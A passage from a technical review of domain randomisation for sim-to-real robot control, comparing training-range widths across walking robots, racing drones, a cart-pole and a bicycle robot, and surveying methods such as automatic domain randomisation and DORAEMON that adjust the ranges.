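| Springs in the joints, absent from training | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

Every controller performed worse with the springs, but those trained with state-dependent torques kept nearly half the commanded speed. Two of the three controllers trained with domain randomisation fell over. On soft, rough ground with altered feet, all three controllers trained with domain randomisation fell within six seconds, and two of the three trained with random forces fell within a minute. All three trained with state-dependent torques stayed up for the full minute.

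The domain-randomised controller in the study was weak even without the springs, reaching only about half the commanded speed with nominal motors. These results therefore don't show that domain randomisation always fails this badly.

When the researchers tested controllers on wider ranges of physical parameters, success fell from 94.1% to 89.5% with domain randomisation and from 99.7% to 98.4% with state-dependent torques. State-dependent torques already gave better results on the ranges that the other controllers had trained on, so better extrapolation doesn't fully explain their advantage outside those ranges. The paper describes the test ranges as 10% wider, but it also lists joint-control gains from 0.45 to 1.55 times nominal, while its widest training range was 0.85 to 1.15.

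The study compared three widths of domain randomisation, which varied masses by up to 20%, 40% and 60%. The middle range gave the smallest error in forward speed, 0.201 metres per second. This matches the error in the study's nominal test, so the comparison probably used nominal parameters too. The narrow range may have done worst in a test so close to nominal because the researchers trained the controllers in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and ran the nominal test in another, MuJoCo, whose physics differs in ways that no parameter range covers. With state-dependent torques, the error in the nominal test was 0.134 metres per second.

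On the real robot, all three methods walked about equally well on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, and the controllers trained with domain randomisation turned most accurately. The researchers then replaced the robot's feet with ones that were each 3 kilograms heavier, added batteries to its body, and had it walk over a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick. Every controller trained with domain randomisation fell. Some of those trained with random forces crossed the mat, while others fell or veered off course. All the controllers trained with state-dependent torques crossed it, although there were only three controllers for each method.

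## Results on real robots

A real robot has one mass, one set of motor strengths and one delay between measuring and acting. If an engineer knew these values exactly and the simulator had the right physics, the best training distribution would have no width. In practice the engineer has only estimates, so the real robot differs by an unknown amount from the nominal system based on them. A controller that is optimal for the nominal system can fail on a robot that is only slightly different.

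The cart with a motor of strength 1 shows how this can happen. A gain of 1 brings the cart to zero in one step. Suppose the real cart's sensor is one step late, so each command responds to the previous position and the first command is zero. From a start at 1, the same gain moves the cart to 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and 1, and this cycle repeats forever. An engineer who suspects a delay could include it in half of the training trials. The table gives the best gain in each case and its cost (the sum of the squared positions after the start).

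| Delay in training | Best gain | Cost without delay | Cost with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 | No limit |
| In half of the trials | 0.54 | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| Always | 0.47 | 0.39 | 1.39 |

In a simulator without the delay, the randomised gain, which was trained on a wider distribution, does slightly worse than the nominal one. On a delayed cart it does almost as well as possible, while the nominal gain does far worse, with a control cost of 133 over 200 steps. For a trial of that length, the randomised gain is the better choice if the chance of a delay is more than about one in 500.

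### Racing drones trained at four widths

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured both effects on two real racing drones with 3-inch and 5-inch propellers. The smaller drone has about half as much thrust for its weight, and its motors spin about 50% faster. They estimated each drone's physical parameters from recordings of manual flights, then trained four specialists for it in simulation. These differed only in whether every parameter varied by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% either side of its estimate during training. They also trained one general policy on ranges designed to cover both drones. All controllers are static and send commands directly to the four motors.

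The course has seven gates in a figure of eight. The reward mostly counts metres of progress towards the next gate, with a small penalty for rotating and a penalty of 10 for crashing. Each controller made three 12-second flights, the first with a full battery and the third with a nearly empty one. The researchers also simulated every flight from the same starting conditions. The table gives the average rewards.

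| Training range | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.9 | 8.1 | 99.3 | 13.0 |
| 10% | 78.0 | 59.7 | 95.4 | 72.2 |
| 20% | 69.7 | 55.6 | 89.6 | 71.3 |
| 30% | 60.6 | 53.6 | 74.1 | 62.9 |
| General policy | 69.8 | 49.3 | 77.5 | 61.1 |

The controllers trained without randomisation scored highest in simulation but failed on both real drones. The one for the small drone passed 5 to 7 gates instead of 46, and the one for the large drone passed 8 to 13 instead of about 59. A range of 10% was enough to prevent this failure. Widening the range beyond 10% lowered the reward on the real drones, as it did in simulation. Ferede and colleagues tried nothing between 0% and 10%, so a narrower range might have done better.

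The specialists with the widest training range lost the fewest points between simulation and reality. On the small drone, the 30% controller lost 7.0 points and the 10% controller lost 18.3. The 30% controller still flew worse than the 10% controller because it had scored much lower in simulation, so a small drop is not evidence of small regret.

Each row of the table comes from one trained network per drone, or a single network for the general policy, so small differences may be due to chance in training. On the large drone, the 10% and 20% controllers scored less than a point apart, and the 20% controller passed slightly more gates. Ferede and colleagues conclude that their reward doesn't quite measure speed. They calculated that the large drone could complete a lap in 1.07 seconds, ignoring air drag. Their fastest controllers took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 in reality, mainly because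 they flew far from the edges of the gates. Even the best controller's regret may therefore be larger than the differences between controllers trained at different widths.

The general policy flew both real drones, with a reward 17% below the best specialist's on the small drone and 15% below on the large one. In simulation, all the specialists crashed in 99.8% to 100% of 1,000 trials on the drone they weren't trained for. Even at a width of 30%, the two drones' training ranges don't overlap, since the thrust coefficient goes up to 18.6 for the small drone and starts at 19.0 for the large one.

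In simulation, the general policy also outscored the 30% specialist on that specialist's own drone. Over 1,000 flights, it averaged 64.7 against 60.0 on the small drone and 76.8 against 74.0 on the large one. This is odd because the general policy's ranges look much wider. One possible reason is that the 30% range allows larger imbalances between propellers, and these matter more than the other variations. Each propeller has a coefficient for how strongly it rolls the drone to one side. If each coefficient varies independently by 30%, a coefficient of 600 can change by 180 in either direction, which makes some simulated drones badly unbalanced. In the general policy's training, all four roll coefficients stay within 50 of a shared value. A static controller can't tell which side of the drone is stronger, so it has to fly more cautiously when large imbalances are common.

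The small drone is outside the general policy's training distribution because its estimated roll coefficients run from 479 to 650, and no two coefficients in training could differ by more than 100. The general policy could still fly it in simulation, but crashed in 5.4% of flights, compared with 1.2% on the better-balanced large drone. On both real drones, the general policy earned a lower reward than the 30% specialist. Imbalance does not explain this, since the simulator already included the estimated coefficients.

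In simulation, Ferede and colleagues also gave the general policy extra inputs, either up to three past commands or states, or the drone's true parameters, exact or with 10% or 20% noise. None of these brought a clear improvement, although a controller that knows the parameters could in principle match every specialist, and the general policy scored 18% and 23% below the unrandomised specialists on the two nominal drones. The researchers suggest that longer training, different training settings or another way of presenting the parameters might help. The way the parameters were presented made a large difference to the generalist that Konstantaropoulos and colleagues trained for many airframes.

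### A walking robot that needed no randomisation

The racing results suggest that some randomisation is essential, but *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) reports otherwise for the Laikago, a four-legged robot. Controllers trained to trot and to pace using only the nominal system worked on the real robot without further training. An earlier project had not managed this with the same robot and the same kinds of movement.

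The nominal controllers tolerated much larger errors than the simulator was likely to have. In simulation, the trotting robot stayed upright for more than 10 seconds with 9 extra kilograms on its body, and the pacing robot did so with 20. Both tolerated a delay of 17 milliseconds. On the real robot, the limits were 10 extra kilograms for trotting, 8 for pacing, and a delay of 16 milliseconds. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5% of the true value, and the real delay is usually under 4 milliseconds. The nominal controllers could therefore already handle the real robot, which left little for a wider training range to improve. The researchers tested only one controller for each gait on the robot, to avoid damaging it.

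Xie and colleagues then looked for why the earlier project had failed and found two differences in design. Their controllers received an estimate of the body's velocity, whereas the earlier ones used only raw sensor readings. Their joints were also much softer. The network sends a target angle to each joint, and a fast inner loop applies a torque proportional to the joint's distance from that target. The constant of proportionality, called the joint gain, was 40 in their experiments and 220 in the earlier project.

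They undid each choice in turn, using a gain of 160 for the stiff joints because higher values could make the robot unstable. They also retrained the altered controllers with randomised mass (±20%), inertia (±50%), joint gain and delay (up to 20 milliseconds). The table gives the largest disturbances the controllers withstood in simulation and the result on the robot.

| Controller | Extra mass, kg | Delay, ms | Sideways push, N | Real robot |
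|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | 20 | 17 | 43 | Worked |
| Pace, no velocity estimate | 18 | 12 | 22 | Failed |
| Pace, no velocity estimate, randomised | 9 | 38 | 13 | Failed |
| Trot | 9 | 17 | 50 | Worked |
| Trot, stiff joints | 18 | 17 | 18 | Failed |
| Trot, stiff joints, randomised | 8 | 41 | 12 | Failed |

Randomisation didn't fix either design. Controllers trained with it tolerated more than twice the delay, which the real robot didn't need, but could carry only about half as much extra mass, even though mass was one of the randomised parameters. Without a velocity estimate, which varying the physical parameters can't provide, the pacing robot often fell sideways, and training with sideways pushes didn't help.

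Controllers with stiff joints failed for a different reason. Stiff joints follow their targets closely, whereas soft joints lag so far behind that the target in effect sets a force. A controller with stiff joints therefore depends on each foot touching the ground when the simulator predicts. On the real robot, feet that had not yet landed sometimes kicked backwards.

Randomisation also reduced the working design's top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the real robot. Varying only one relevant parameter worked better. A controller trained with delays of up to 20 milliseconds, and no other randomisation, tolerated delays of 32 milliseconds on the real robot, compared with 17 milliseconds in simulation for controllers trained without randomisation. Xie and colleagues recommend randomising only where tests show a need.

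Even without randomised parameters, training included some variation because the learning algorithm added random noise to the network's commands, which took the robot into states off its usual path. Xie and colleagues credit this noise for the robot's ability to move sideways and turn, which they never explicitly trained. They expect running and jumping to be harder to transfer. He and Xu recall a 2018 project on another quadruped in which randomisation wasn't enough until the researchers improved their model of the motors. The researchers then randomised only the remaining uncertainty.

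### Fast tasks and jerky commands

Xu and Tran tested a gentle task and a violent one on the same cart-pole. For the gentle task, balancing the pole, they trained a controller only on the nominal system, from starts within about 5 degrees of upright. The controller balanced the real pole and recovered from taps that pushed it up to 14 degrees from upright.

Swinging the pole up from hanging takes large, well-timed pushes. A controller trained on the nominal system did this in simulation, but on the real machine its voltage jumped from −6.5 to 9.1 within 0.02 seconds. The cart slipped, and one of its plastic wheels broke in less than two seconds. Such rapid switching is close to optimal in a simulator where the wheels never slip.

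Xu and Tran therefore added a filter that moves the voltage only a thirtieth of the way towards the network's command every 0.01 seconds. They then compared several training ranges, most of which started at zero width and grew during early training. They tested the controllers in simulation, with and without noise in the measurements and commands, and then on the real machine. Rewards are negative, so values nearer zero are better.

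| Randomised in training | Reward, almost no disturbance | Swing-ups out of 100, severe disturbance | Real machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1,334 | 83 | Failed |
| Three motor parameters, ±5% | −1,371 | 100 | Worked |
| The same three and hinge damping, ±10% | −1,329 | 88 | Failed |
| All parameters, ±10% | −1,331 | 88 | Failed |

The only controller that worked had the lowest reward of the four in the almost undisturbed simulation. It took 15 to 40 seconds to get the real pole up and balanced, while one of the failed controllers swung the pole for 200 seconds without getting it close enough to upright for the balancing controller to take over. Some randomisation helped in this experiment and more did not, but the reason is unclear because the number of parameters, the width and, in one case, the speed at which the range grew all changed together. The researchers describe their evidence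 as limited.

The same contrast appears on a robot that has to react much faster. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained a two-wheeled robot that rode mountain-bike trails at an average of 3.3 metres per second. In simulation, a controller trained without randomisation or sensor noise stayed up in 88% to 97% of runs, depending on trail difficulty, compared with 78% to 94% for the corresponding randomised controller. On the real robot, controllers trained without randomisation vibrated so strongly that the robot fell at once. Because the experiment removed sensor noise and parameter randomisation together, it doesn't show which of them prevents the vibration.

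In both failures, the commands changed too quickly for the hardware. A smoothing filter or a penalty on abrupt changes addresses this directly, and the walking robot of Xie and colleagues had a light filter on its joint targets. But filtering was not enough for the cart-pole, because the filtered controller trained without randomisation never got the real pole near upright.

### Which parameters to vary

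The effect of randomising a parameter by ±10% depends on the parameter. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy*, examined four parameters of the Crazyflie, the small drone that Eschmann and colleagues also flew. Engineers can measure its mass and inertia accurately, so randomising them only made training harder and the controller worse. The motors' response time had little effect on the flight, so randomising it did not help either. Small errors in the thrust coefficient, which sets how much lift a propeller produces at a given speed, greatly reduced performance, and randomising it made the controller considerably more robust.

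These results match the product VH in the linear theory, where a parameter's contribution to the loss depends on both its variance and how sensitive the cost is to it. They also show that randomising a sensitive parameter is worthwhile only when its value is uncertain. The researchers' full method had less than half the tracking error of earlier learned controllers, but it includes four other changes, among them a penalty on abrupt commands, so the choice of parameters accounts for only part of the gain.

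Xu and Tran's successful ranges also covered properties of the motor, including the torque it produces for a given current. They chose these parameters because a sensitivity analysis had ranked their influence as low to moderate, and they wanted to keep the simulated machine close to the nominal one. This is nearly the opposite of randomising the most sensitive parameter, although both studies ended up varying motor strength.

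Randomising the bicycle robot's actuator gains had no clear benefit and didn't improve success on the real robot. Engineers choose these gains, which are settings of the inner control loop, so there may have been little uncertainty to protect against. Jenelten and colleagues randomised fewer parameters than an earlier project on the same robot, but over wider ranges, because this made training easier to tune. They drew friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1.2, mass within 10% of nominal and the centre of mass within 3 centimetres.

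Jenelten and colleagues analysed 67 outdoor runs, 20 of which ended because of wheel slip. Another 23 ended when the robot left the track, 14 when it hit roots, thin trunks or other obstacles too narrow for its terrain map, and 10 when the map itself was wrong. They conclude that the robot was limited mainly by what it could perceive, which training on a wider range of masses or frictions wouldn't change. On the last day of testing they used slightly wider training ranges, and the distance the robot covered before falling didn't differ significantly from the two other days they compared. They had also changed the perception system, so this is weak evidence about width.

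Engineers also have to choose how widely to vary the starting states in training. *AffordSim* (2026) reports a test in which a real robot arm had to pick up a banana and put it on a plate. The banana always started within the same 10-centimetre window, but the controllers had trained on simulated demonstrations with windows of different sizes. The best controller, a large pretrained model called Pi 0.5, succeeded in 1 of 10 trials when the banana's position did not vary in the demonstrations, 3 with a 10-centimetre window, 4 with 15 centimetres, 5 with 20 and 4 with 30.

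Training on twice the test width did slightly better than training on the test width, although a difference of two trials in ten could easily be chance. The number of demonstrations grew with the area of the window, from 300 to 2,700, so if the windows share a centre, about 300 demonstrations fell inside the test window every time. Widening the range then added demonstrations around the test window without reducing the number inside it, as it would with a fixed training budget.

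### Rankings that reverse between simulation and hardware

On the racing drones and the bicycle robot, the controllers that did best in the nominal simulation failed on the real machine. *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar reversal in a slow task with a much cruder simulator. An industrial arm had to move its tip to a target using two joints, then hold it there. In the unrandomised simulator, the joints reached the commanded speed instantly and the measurements had no delay or noise.

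The researchers widened the range of each simulator parameter until a controller trained without randomisation lost more than 10% of its performance, rather than trying to match the simulator to the real arm. The resulting ranges allowed delays of up to one second, noise of up to 10%, and joint stiffness and damping that varied by a factor of 100. The researchers compared a controller trained with all of this randomisation from the start to one trained with none, and to several that got it only in the last 9 million of 40 million training steps.

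The fully randomised controller did worst in training, ending 14% below an exact solver on a scale where a random controller is 100% below. The others ended about 4% below. On the real arm it did best, and its results were within the range expected from training, while the other controllers did substantially worse than in simulation. Very wide ranges therefore helped when the nominal model was poor. Caution also did little harm in this task, since the real arm moved at about a third of the maximum speed used in training and had ten seconds to reach each target. On the racing drones, where the reward depends on speed and the researchers had fitted the model to flight data, widening the training ranges from 10% to 30% lowered the real reward by 10% on the small drone and 13% on the large one.

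A change to the training method can also matter more on hardware than in simulation. In Crazyflie experiments by Chen and colleagues, using more simulated data for each update barely changed the simulated results but improved the real flights.

Comparisons that mix simulated and real results are especially hard to interpret. Jenelten and colleagues estimate that specialising on one trail makes their robot about 1.7 times as fast. They calculated this by dividing a specialist's speed on a simulated copy of the trail by a generalist's speed on the real one. They never ran the specialist on the real trail, and they expect it would probably fail there because it had memorised the simulated terrain.

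The reversals make it unsafe to choose a width by the controller's score on the nominal system. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) describes the usual alternative, in which engineers adjust the randomisation after testing the controller on the real machine. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends also testing in simulation with parameters, delays and sensor conditions not used in training.

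Two of the hardware studies suggest that tests in altered simulators can catch some failures. In Xu and Tran's study, the controller that succeeded on hardware was also the only one that swung the simulated pole up every time under severe disturbance. In Xie and colleagues' simulations, both designs that failed on the robot withstood much weaker sideways pushes than the designs that worked. The racing-drone study's only altered simulation was of the other drone, and specialists of every width crashed on it. Jenelten and colleagues compared their controllers with all randomisation switched off. Neither of these last two experiments shows whether a moderately altered simulator would have revealed the unrandomised controllers' weaknesses before they were run on the real machine.

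## Methods for setting the training range

Engineers usually choose training ranges by hand and adjust them after trying the controller on the real machine. Several methods instead change the training distribution automatically, and they differ mainly in the information they use. Methods that have no recordings from the real machine rely on the controller's performance in simulation, and they usually widen the range for as long as the controller performs adequately. If recordings are available, an engineer can narrow the range to systems that move as the real machine did.

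### Widening while the controller copes

The best-known rule is automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI introduced in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). The team used it to train a controller and a vision network entirely in simulation, and the two then solved a Rubik's cube with a real five-fingered hand. Each parameter starts with a uniform range of almost zero width. In some trials, the simulator sets one parameter to the edge of its range, and if the controller's average return in those trials passes a threshold, that edge moves outwards. Akkaya and colleagues report much better transfer to the real hand, and controllers with memory showed clear signs of adapting during a trial.

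*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) criticises the rule for wasting trials. The original version spends half its training time at the edges of the range, and each result there can move the range of at most one parameter. Testing one edge at a time also gives little information about the corners, where several parameters are extreme at once.

Their own method, DORAEMON, solves a constrained problem instead:

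$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathcal{H}(\nu_\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{G}(\theta,\phi)\ge\alpha .$$

Here θ is the controller's weights and ν_φ is the training distribution, whose shape depends on the adjustable numbers φ. The entropy, 𝓗(ν_φ) = −E[log ν_φ(ξ)], measures how spread out the distribution is. For a uniform range it equals the logarithm of the range's volume, so doubling the range of one parameter adds 0.69. 𝒢 is the probability that the controller succeeds on a system drawn from ν_φ, and α is the lowest success rate the engineer will accept, which is 0.5 in most of the experiments. The engineer has to define success, for example as a return above a threshold.

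Training alternates between the two sets of numbers. After a batch of K trials, reinforcement learning updates the controller. The program then searches for a wider distribution, using the same trials to estimate the success rate under each candidate:

$$\hat{\mathcal{G}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\nu_{\text{new}}(\xi_k)}{\nu_{\text{old}}(\xi_k)}\,\sigma_k ,$$

where σ_k is 1 if trial k succeeded and 0 if it failed. A success on a system that the new distribution would draw three times as often counts three times. The estimate becomes unreliable when the two distributions differ a lot, so the method limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. This divergence is infinite if the new distribution covers any region where the old one had no probability, so the method can't widen a uniform range. Tiboni and colleagues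 use Beta distributions instead, which can concentrate near one value and still give every value in an interval some probability. If the success rate drops below α, the program moves to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success before it tries to widen again.

The choice of α determines how much of the training is spent on impossible systems. In one example, a cart has to hold its position on a slope, but its motor is strong enough only up to a critical angle. Suppose the controller can hold the cart on every slope below that angle and the simulator draws slopes uniformly up to some limit. The success rate is then the critical angle divided by the limit, so the limit can grow until the rate falls to α, which happens at 1/α times the critical angle. At that limit, half the training slopes are too steep for any controller if α = 0.5, and a tenth are if α = 0.9. In the experiment,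 controllers trained with different values of α all learned to hold the cart on every feasible slope, so the impossible trials did little harm in this simple task. On two harder tasks, a walker and a swimmer, performance fell late in training. Tiboni and colleagues think that harder or impossible systems destabilised the training, and they keep the best controller found during it.

Widening also lowers performance. In tests on the hopper, success meant a return of at least 1,400, 1,600 or 1,800. The method widened the distribution as far as each threshold allowed, and the median return fell towards the threshold. That median is over the whole training distribution, so an ordinary hopper may have scored higher, but the widening rule does not protect any return it earns above the threshold.

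Capuano and colleagues provide a small test of what happens when the threshold is too easy. They trained a laser-pulse controller with memory on a uniform range of 1.5 to 2.5, chosen by hand around an estimated value of 2. They compared it with a controller of the same design trained with DORAEMON, which could draw values anywhere from 1 to 3.5. The table gives the average peak intensity over ten trials, as a percentage of the maximum.

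| Test value | Uniform, 1.5 to 2.5 | DORAEMON, within 1 to 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 88.7 | 86.0 |
| 2.08 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| 2.87 | 79.3 | 79.3 |

DORAEMON did slightly worse than the hand-picked uniform range at the two values inside that range. At 2.87, outside the range, the average intensities were equal, but DORAEMON reached 80% intensity in four of ten trials and the uniform range in two. Capuano and colleagues write that DORAEMON did better around the estimate of 2, but these intensities don't support that.

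A trial counted as a success if it reached 65% intensity, and even the DORAEMON controller's worst test trial reached 75%, so nothing stopped the training distribution from widening. It covered the interval from 1 to 3.5 evenly after about 4 of its 20 updates, so most of the training was ordinary uniform randomisation over a wider range. The experiment mainly compares two widths, and the differences near the estimate, one to three points, are small compared with the variation between trials.

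The study's memoryless controllers don't settle the question of width either. At 2.08, the one trained on 1 to 3 had a higher average intensity than the one trained on 1.5 to 2.5 (84.9% against 80.4%) but a lower success rate. The reported figures for the controller trained on 1 to 3 are inconsistent, though. It is listed as reaching 80% intensity in 50% of trials, but its worst trial is listed at 82%, so one of these figures must be wrong.

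### Starting from a wide guess

An engineer can also begin with a deliberately wide guess and let training concentrate on part of it. Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, start with a guess p that may include impossible systems, and learn a second distribution, p_φ, from which the simulator draws the training systems. Their update raises

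$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\log p_\phi(\xi)\big]-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\phi),$$

where J is the controller's return, rescaled to have an average near zero, and c is a weight. The first term moves the draws towards systems with high returns, and the second keeps them from straying too far from the guess. Writing out the divergence turns the objective into the average of (J + c) log p_φ over the guess, plus a constant. For a fixed controller, if p_φ can take any value at each system, the best choice is

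$$p_\phi(\xi)\;\propto\;p(\xi)\,\big(J(\pi,\xi)+c\big),$$

as long as J + c is positive. Suppose half the systems in the guess have a rescaled return of 1 and the other half −1. With c = 2, the simulator draws the easy systems three times as often as the hard ones. With c = 10, it draws them only 1.2 times as often. Systems for which J + c is negative drop out of training altogether.

The rule provides no way to distinguish an impossible system from one the controller hasn't yet learned to handle, so it tends to favour easy systems. Mozifian and colleagues reduced this bias by combining the rule with EPOpt, which trains only on the worst trials. The learned range for the hopper's torso size was about 0 to 0.14 with EPOpt, compared with about 0 to 0.09 without it.

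In that experiment, the wide guess for torso size ran from −0.1 to 0.2, but the test covered only 0.01 to 0.09, so uniform training over the guess drew about 27% of its samples from the test region. Training with the learned distribution passed a return of 3,000 in about half as many rounds as uniform training, and its final returns were higher and more consistent. Both methods used EPOpt.

The same paper measures how much reward a single controller loses across many hoppers, compared with controllers trained separately for each one. The researchers used PPO to train a controller at each point on a grid of physical parameters and recorded the best reward at each point. They then trained one controller on the whole grid with uniform sampling, and another with the learned distribution. The uniformly trained controller did worst, and neither single controller matched the separate ones.

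The separate controllers trained for 4 million simulated steps each and 4 billion in total, so the grid had about 1,000 points. The controller with the learned distribution trained for 12 million steps, or about 12,000 per grid point, so much of its shortfall may come from too little training. It also received the physical parameters as inputs, so it didn't need a single behavior to cover unknown parameter values.

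The learned distributions kept some impossible systems. When the researchers randomised one parameter at a time, they obtained these ranges for the hopper:

| Parameter | Wide guess | Learned range |
|---|---|---|
| Torso size | −0.1 to 0.2 | 0.0015 to 0.09 |
| Density | 10 to 5,000 | 400 to 4,000 |
| Friction | −3 to 10 | −3 to 3 |
| Joint damping | −10 to 30 | −1 to 26 |

The torso range was almost the same across seven runs. But the friction range still includes negative values, which no real surface has. The returns alone can't rule out a physically impossible system if the simulated hopper moves well on it.

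Tiboni and colleagues compared all these rules on a robot arm that pushes a box with a hidden centre of mass to within 3 centimetres of a target. They randomised 17 parameters and tested each method in simulation, on systems drawn uniformly from the full range, and in 30 real trials.

| Training distribution | Success in simulation | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal system only | 15.1% | 4 of 30 |
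| Uniform over the full range | 0.02% | 0 of 30 |
| Automatic domain randomisation | 30.5% | 8 of 30 |
| Learned distribution of Mozifian and colleagues | 37.8% | 14 of 30 |
| DORAEMON | 66.6% | 18 of 30 |

All ten controllers trained on the full range from the start learned nothing useful. Widening the range gradually helped, probably because the controllers learned the task on a few similar systems before training on the rest. On the real arm, the two best methods differed by four successes out of 30, which could be chance, but the gap in simulation is much larger. The method of Mozifian and colleagues needs extra trials to evaluate the controller across the wide guess, and Tiboni and colleagues found that this scaled badly to 17 parameters. No controller in the comparison was trained specifically for the real box, so DORAEMON's regret on it is unknown.

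### Choosing systems inside a fixed range

Active sampling keeps the limits of the range fixed and changes how often the simulator draws each system within it. Active Domain Randomization (Mehta et al., 2020) trains a second controller to pick the parameters, rewarding it when the main controller behaves differently on the chosen system than on a reference system. Another network supplies the reward by learning to tell trials on the two systems apart. The engineer must provide the range and the reference system. If the reference is the nominal system, the reward shifts training away from it, which is a disadvantage when the test system is close to nominal.

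Xu, Ma and Li (2022), in *Quantification before Selection*, object that the method needs extra networks and assumes that some parameter settings are more informative than others, which may not hold for every parameter. Their alternative, Active Dynamics Preference, scores each system by how badly the value network predicted its rewards. Large errors suggest that the controller still has something to learn there. The program divides each parameter's range into small bins and records the latest score and number of visits for each. In each round it draws candidate systems, ranks them by score and by visits, and trains on those with high scores and few visits. It shifts the balance between the two rankings during training, according to whether the controller's return on separate validation systems has improved.

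Xu and colleagues trained controllers for four simulated robots on parameters from 0.8 to 1.2 times their defaults, then tested them on parameters from 0.2 to 2.0 times the defaults. The table gives average returns with seven parameters randomised.

| Robot | Uniform draws | EPOpt | Active Dynamics Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 804 | 1,038 | 956 |
| Walker | 1,738 | 1,617 | 2,155 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,048 | 2,167 | 3,093 |
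| Ant | 1,733 | 1,307 | 1,793 |

Active sampling beat uniform sampling on all four robots, but only the walker's gain was large, and the standard deviation of the walker's returns was about 1,000. The test range was much wider than the training range, so these results don't show how active sampling performs on a narrower test. On the hopper, the active sampler mostly chose feet close to the nominal mass early in training and increasingly chose very light and very heavy ones later, so the nominal hopper got a smaller share of the training by the end. For an adaptive controller, this also shifts the prior, as in the curriculum experiments of Jiang and colleagues.

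In the single-parameter experiments, HalfCheetah's return hardly changed when its shin mass or foot friction varied from 0.2 to 2.0 times the default. Surprisingly, controllers trained with uniform draws of these parameters did poorly, while those trained with active sampling did much better. In the linear theory, randomising such a parameter doesn't hurt the controller, so the poor results must arise in training. Xu and colleagues suggest that uniform draws make the value network's targets unstable, though they don't test this separately.

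### Adding uncertainties in stages

Instead of widening every parameter's range together, an engineer can introduce the sources of variation one after another. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems*, did this for a simulated car powertrain, where the controller has to suppress vibration. They trained for 500 trials in five stages:

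- the nominal system
- masses varying by 50% either way, with varying target positions
- damping varying by 50% as well
- a fixed gap between moving parts, which makes the system nonlinear
- a gap of varying size

From the second stage on, each trial uses a system chosen from the stages reached so far. To keep the network from forgetting earlier stages, the researchers add a penalty to the training objective,

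$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j-\theta_j^*)^2 .$$

θ* is the set of weights at the end of the previous stage, and F_j measures how strongly weight j affects the controller's commands. The penalty makes it costly to change weights that matter for earlier systems. As in their other powertrain study, the learned part only corrects a conventional controller.

The table gives the size of the tracking error on the nominal system and on 100 randomly varied ones. The two tests use different target positions, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

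| Controller | Nominal system | Random systems, mean | Random systems, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller only | 0.589 | 0.715 | 0.738 |
| Conventional, plus all uncertainties from the start | 0.881 | 0.736 | 0.304 |
| Conventional, plus staged uncertainties | 0.717 | 0.640 | 0.220 |
| Staged uncertainties, no conventional controller | 0.752 | 0.809 | 0.305 |

The conventional controller did best on the nominal system, the exact system it was designed for. Error on that system was 22% higher with staged training and 50% higher with training on everything at once. On the random systems, staged training did best, but only when combined with the conventional controller.

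Training order may not be the only reason for the staged controller's lower error near the nominal system. If the simulator picks evenly among the available stages, only about 17% of the staged controller's trials include the gap, compared with all of the other controller's trials. The staged controller would then have trained on a distribution more concentrated near the nominal system, which alone could explain the lower error. A fairer comparison would draw the same mixture of systems in random order.

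### Fitting the range to recordings

Engineers can use recordings from the real machine to choose simulator parameters that reproduce its behaviour. SimOpt (Chebotar et al., 2018) trains a controller on the current distribution, runs it on the real machine, shifts the distribution to reduce the difference between the real and simulated trajectories, and repeats. This has the advantage of recording the states that the current controller visits, but it requires repeated trials on hardware with controllers that may not be safe yet.

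Other methods use only recordings made beforehand. DROID searches for parameters that make the simulator reproduce a single human demonstration. BayesSim trains a network to estimate which parameters are plausible given the recordings. DROPO fits a normal distribution over the parameters, with an average and a spread, by choosing the one that makes the recorded movements most likely. It can work with any simulator, because its search doesn't require derivatives. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, the first version of their paper on statistical guarantees, report that DROPO transferred better than DROID, BayesSim and uniform randomisation on standard benchmarks. They write the objective as

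$$\max_{\mu,\Sigma}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[P_\xi(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\big],$$

where recording i consists of a state s_i, the command a_i and the state s_i′ that followed. P_ξ is the probability of that next state in a simulator with parameters ξ, and μ and Σ are the average and variance of the fitted distribution.

Suppose an engineer fits a training distribution for the cart's motor strength b to 20 recorded pushes of size 1, each measured with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The average movement gives an estimate of b that is typically wrong by 0.1/√20, or about 0.022, so a sensible training distribution would have about that spread. But the fitted spread depends on how much the 20 movements differ from one another. If they vary no more than the simulator's noise predicts, the best fit has zero spread and puts all its weight on a single, slightly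 wrong value of b. With one real motor and the correct noise level, this happens in about 61% of data sets.

Setting the simulator's noise too low makes the fitted spread too wide. If the real noise is 0.2 but the simulator has 0.1, the extra variation is fitted as a spread of 0.17 in motor strength, although the machine has only one motor. More recordings would not shrink this spread. It might still help the controller by substituting for effects that the simulator lacks.

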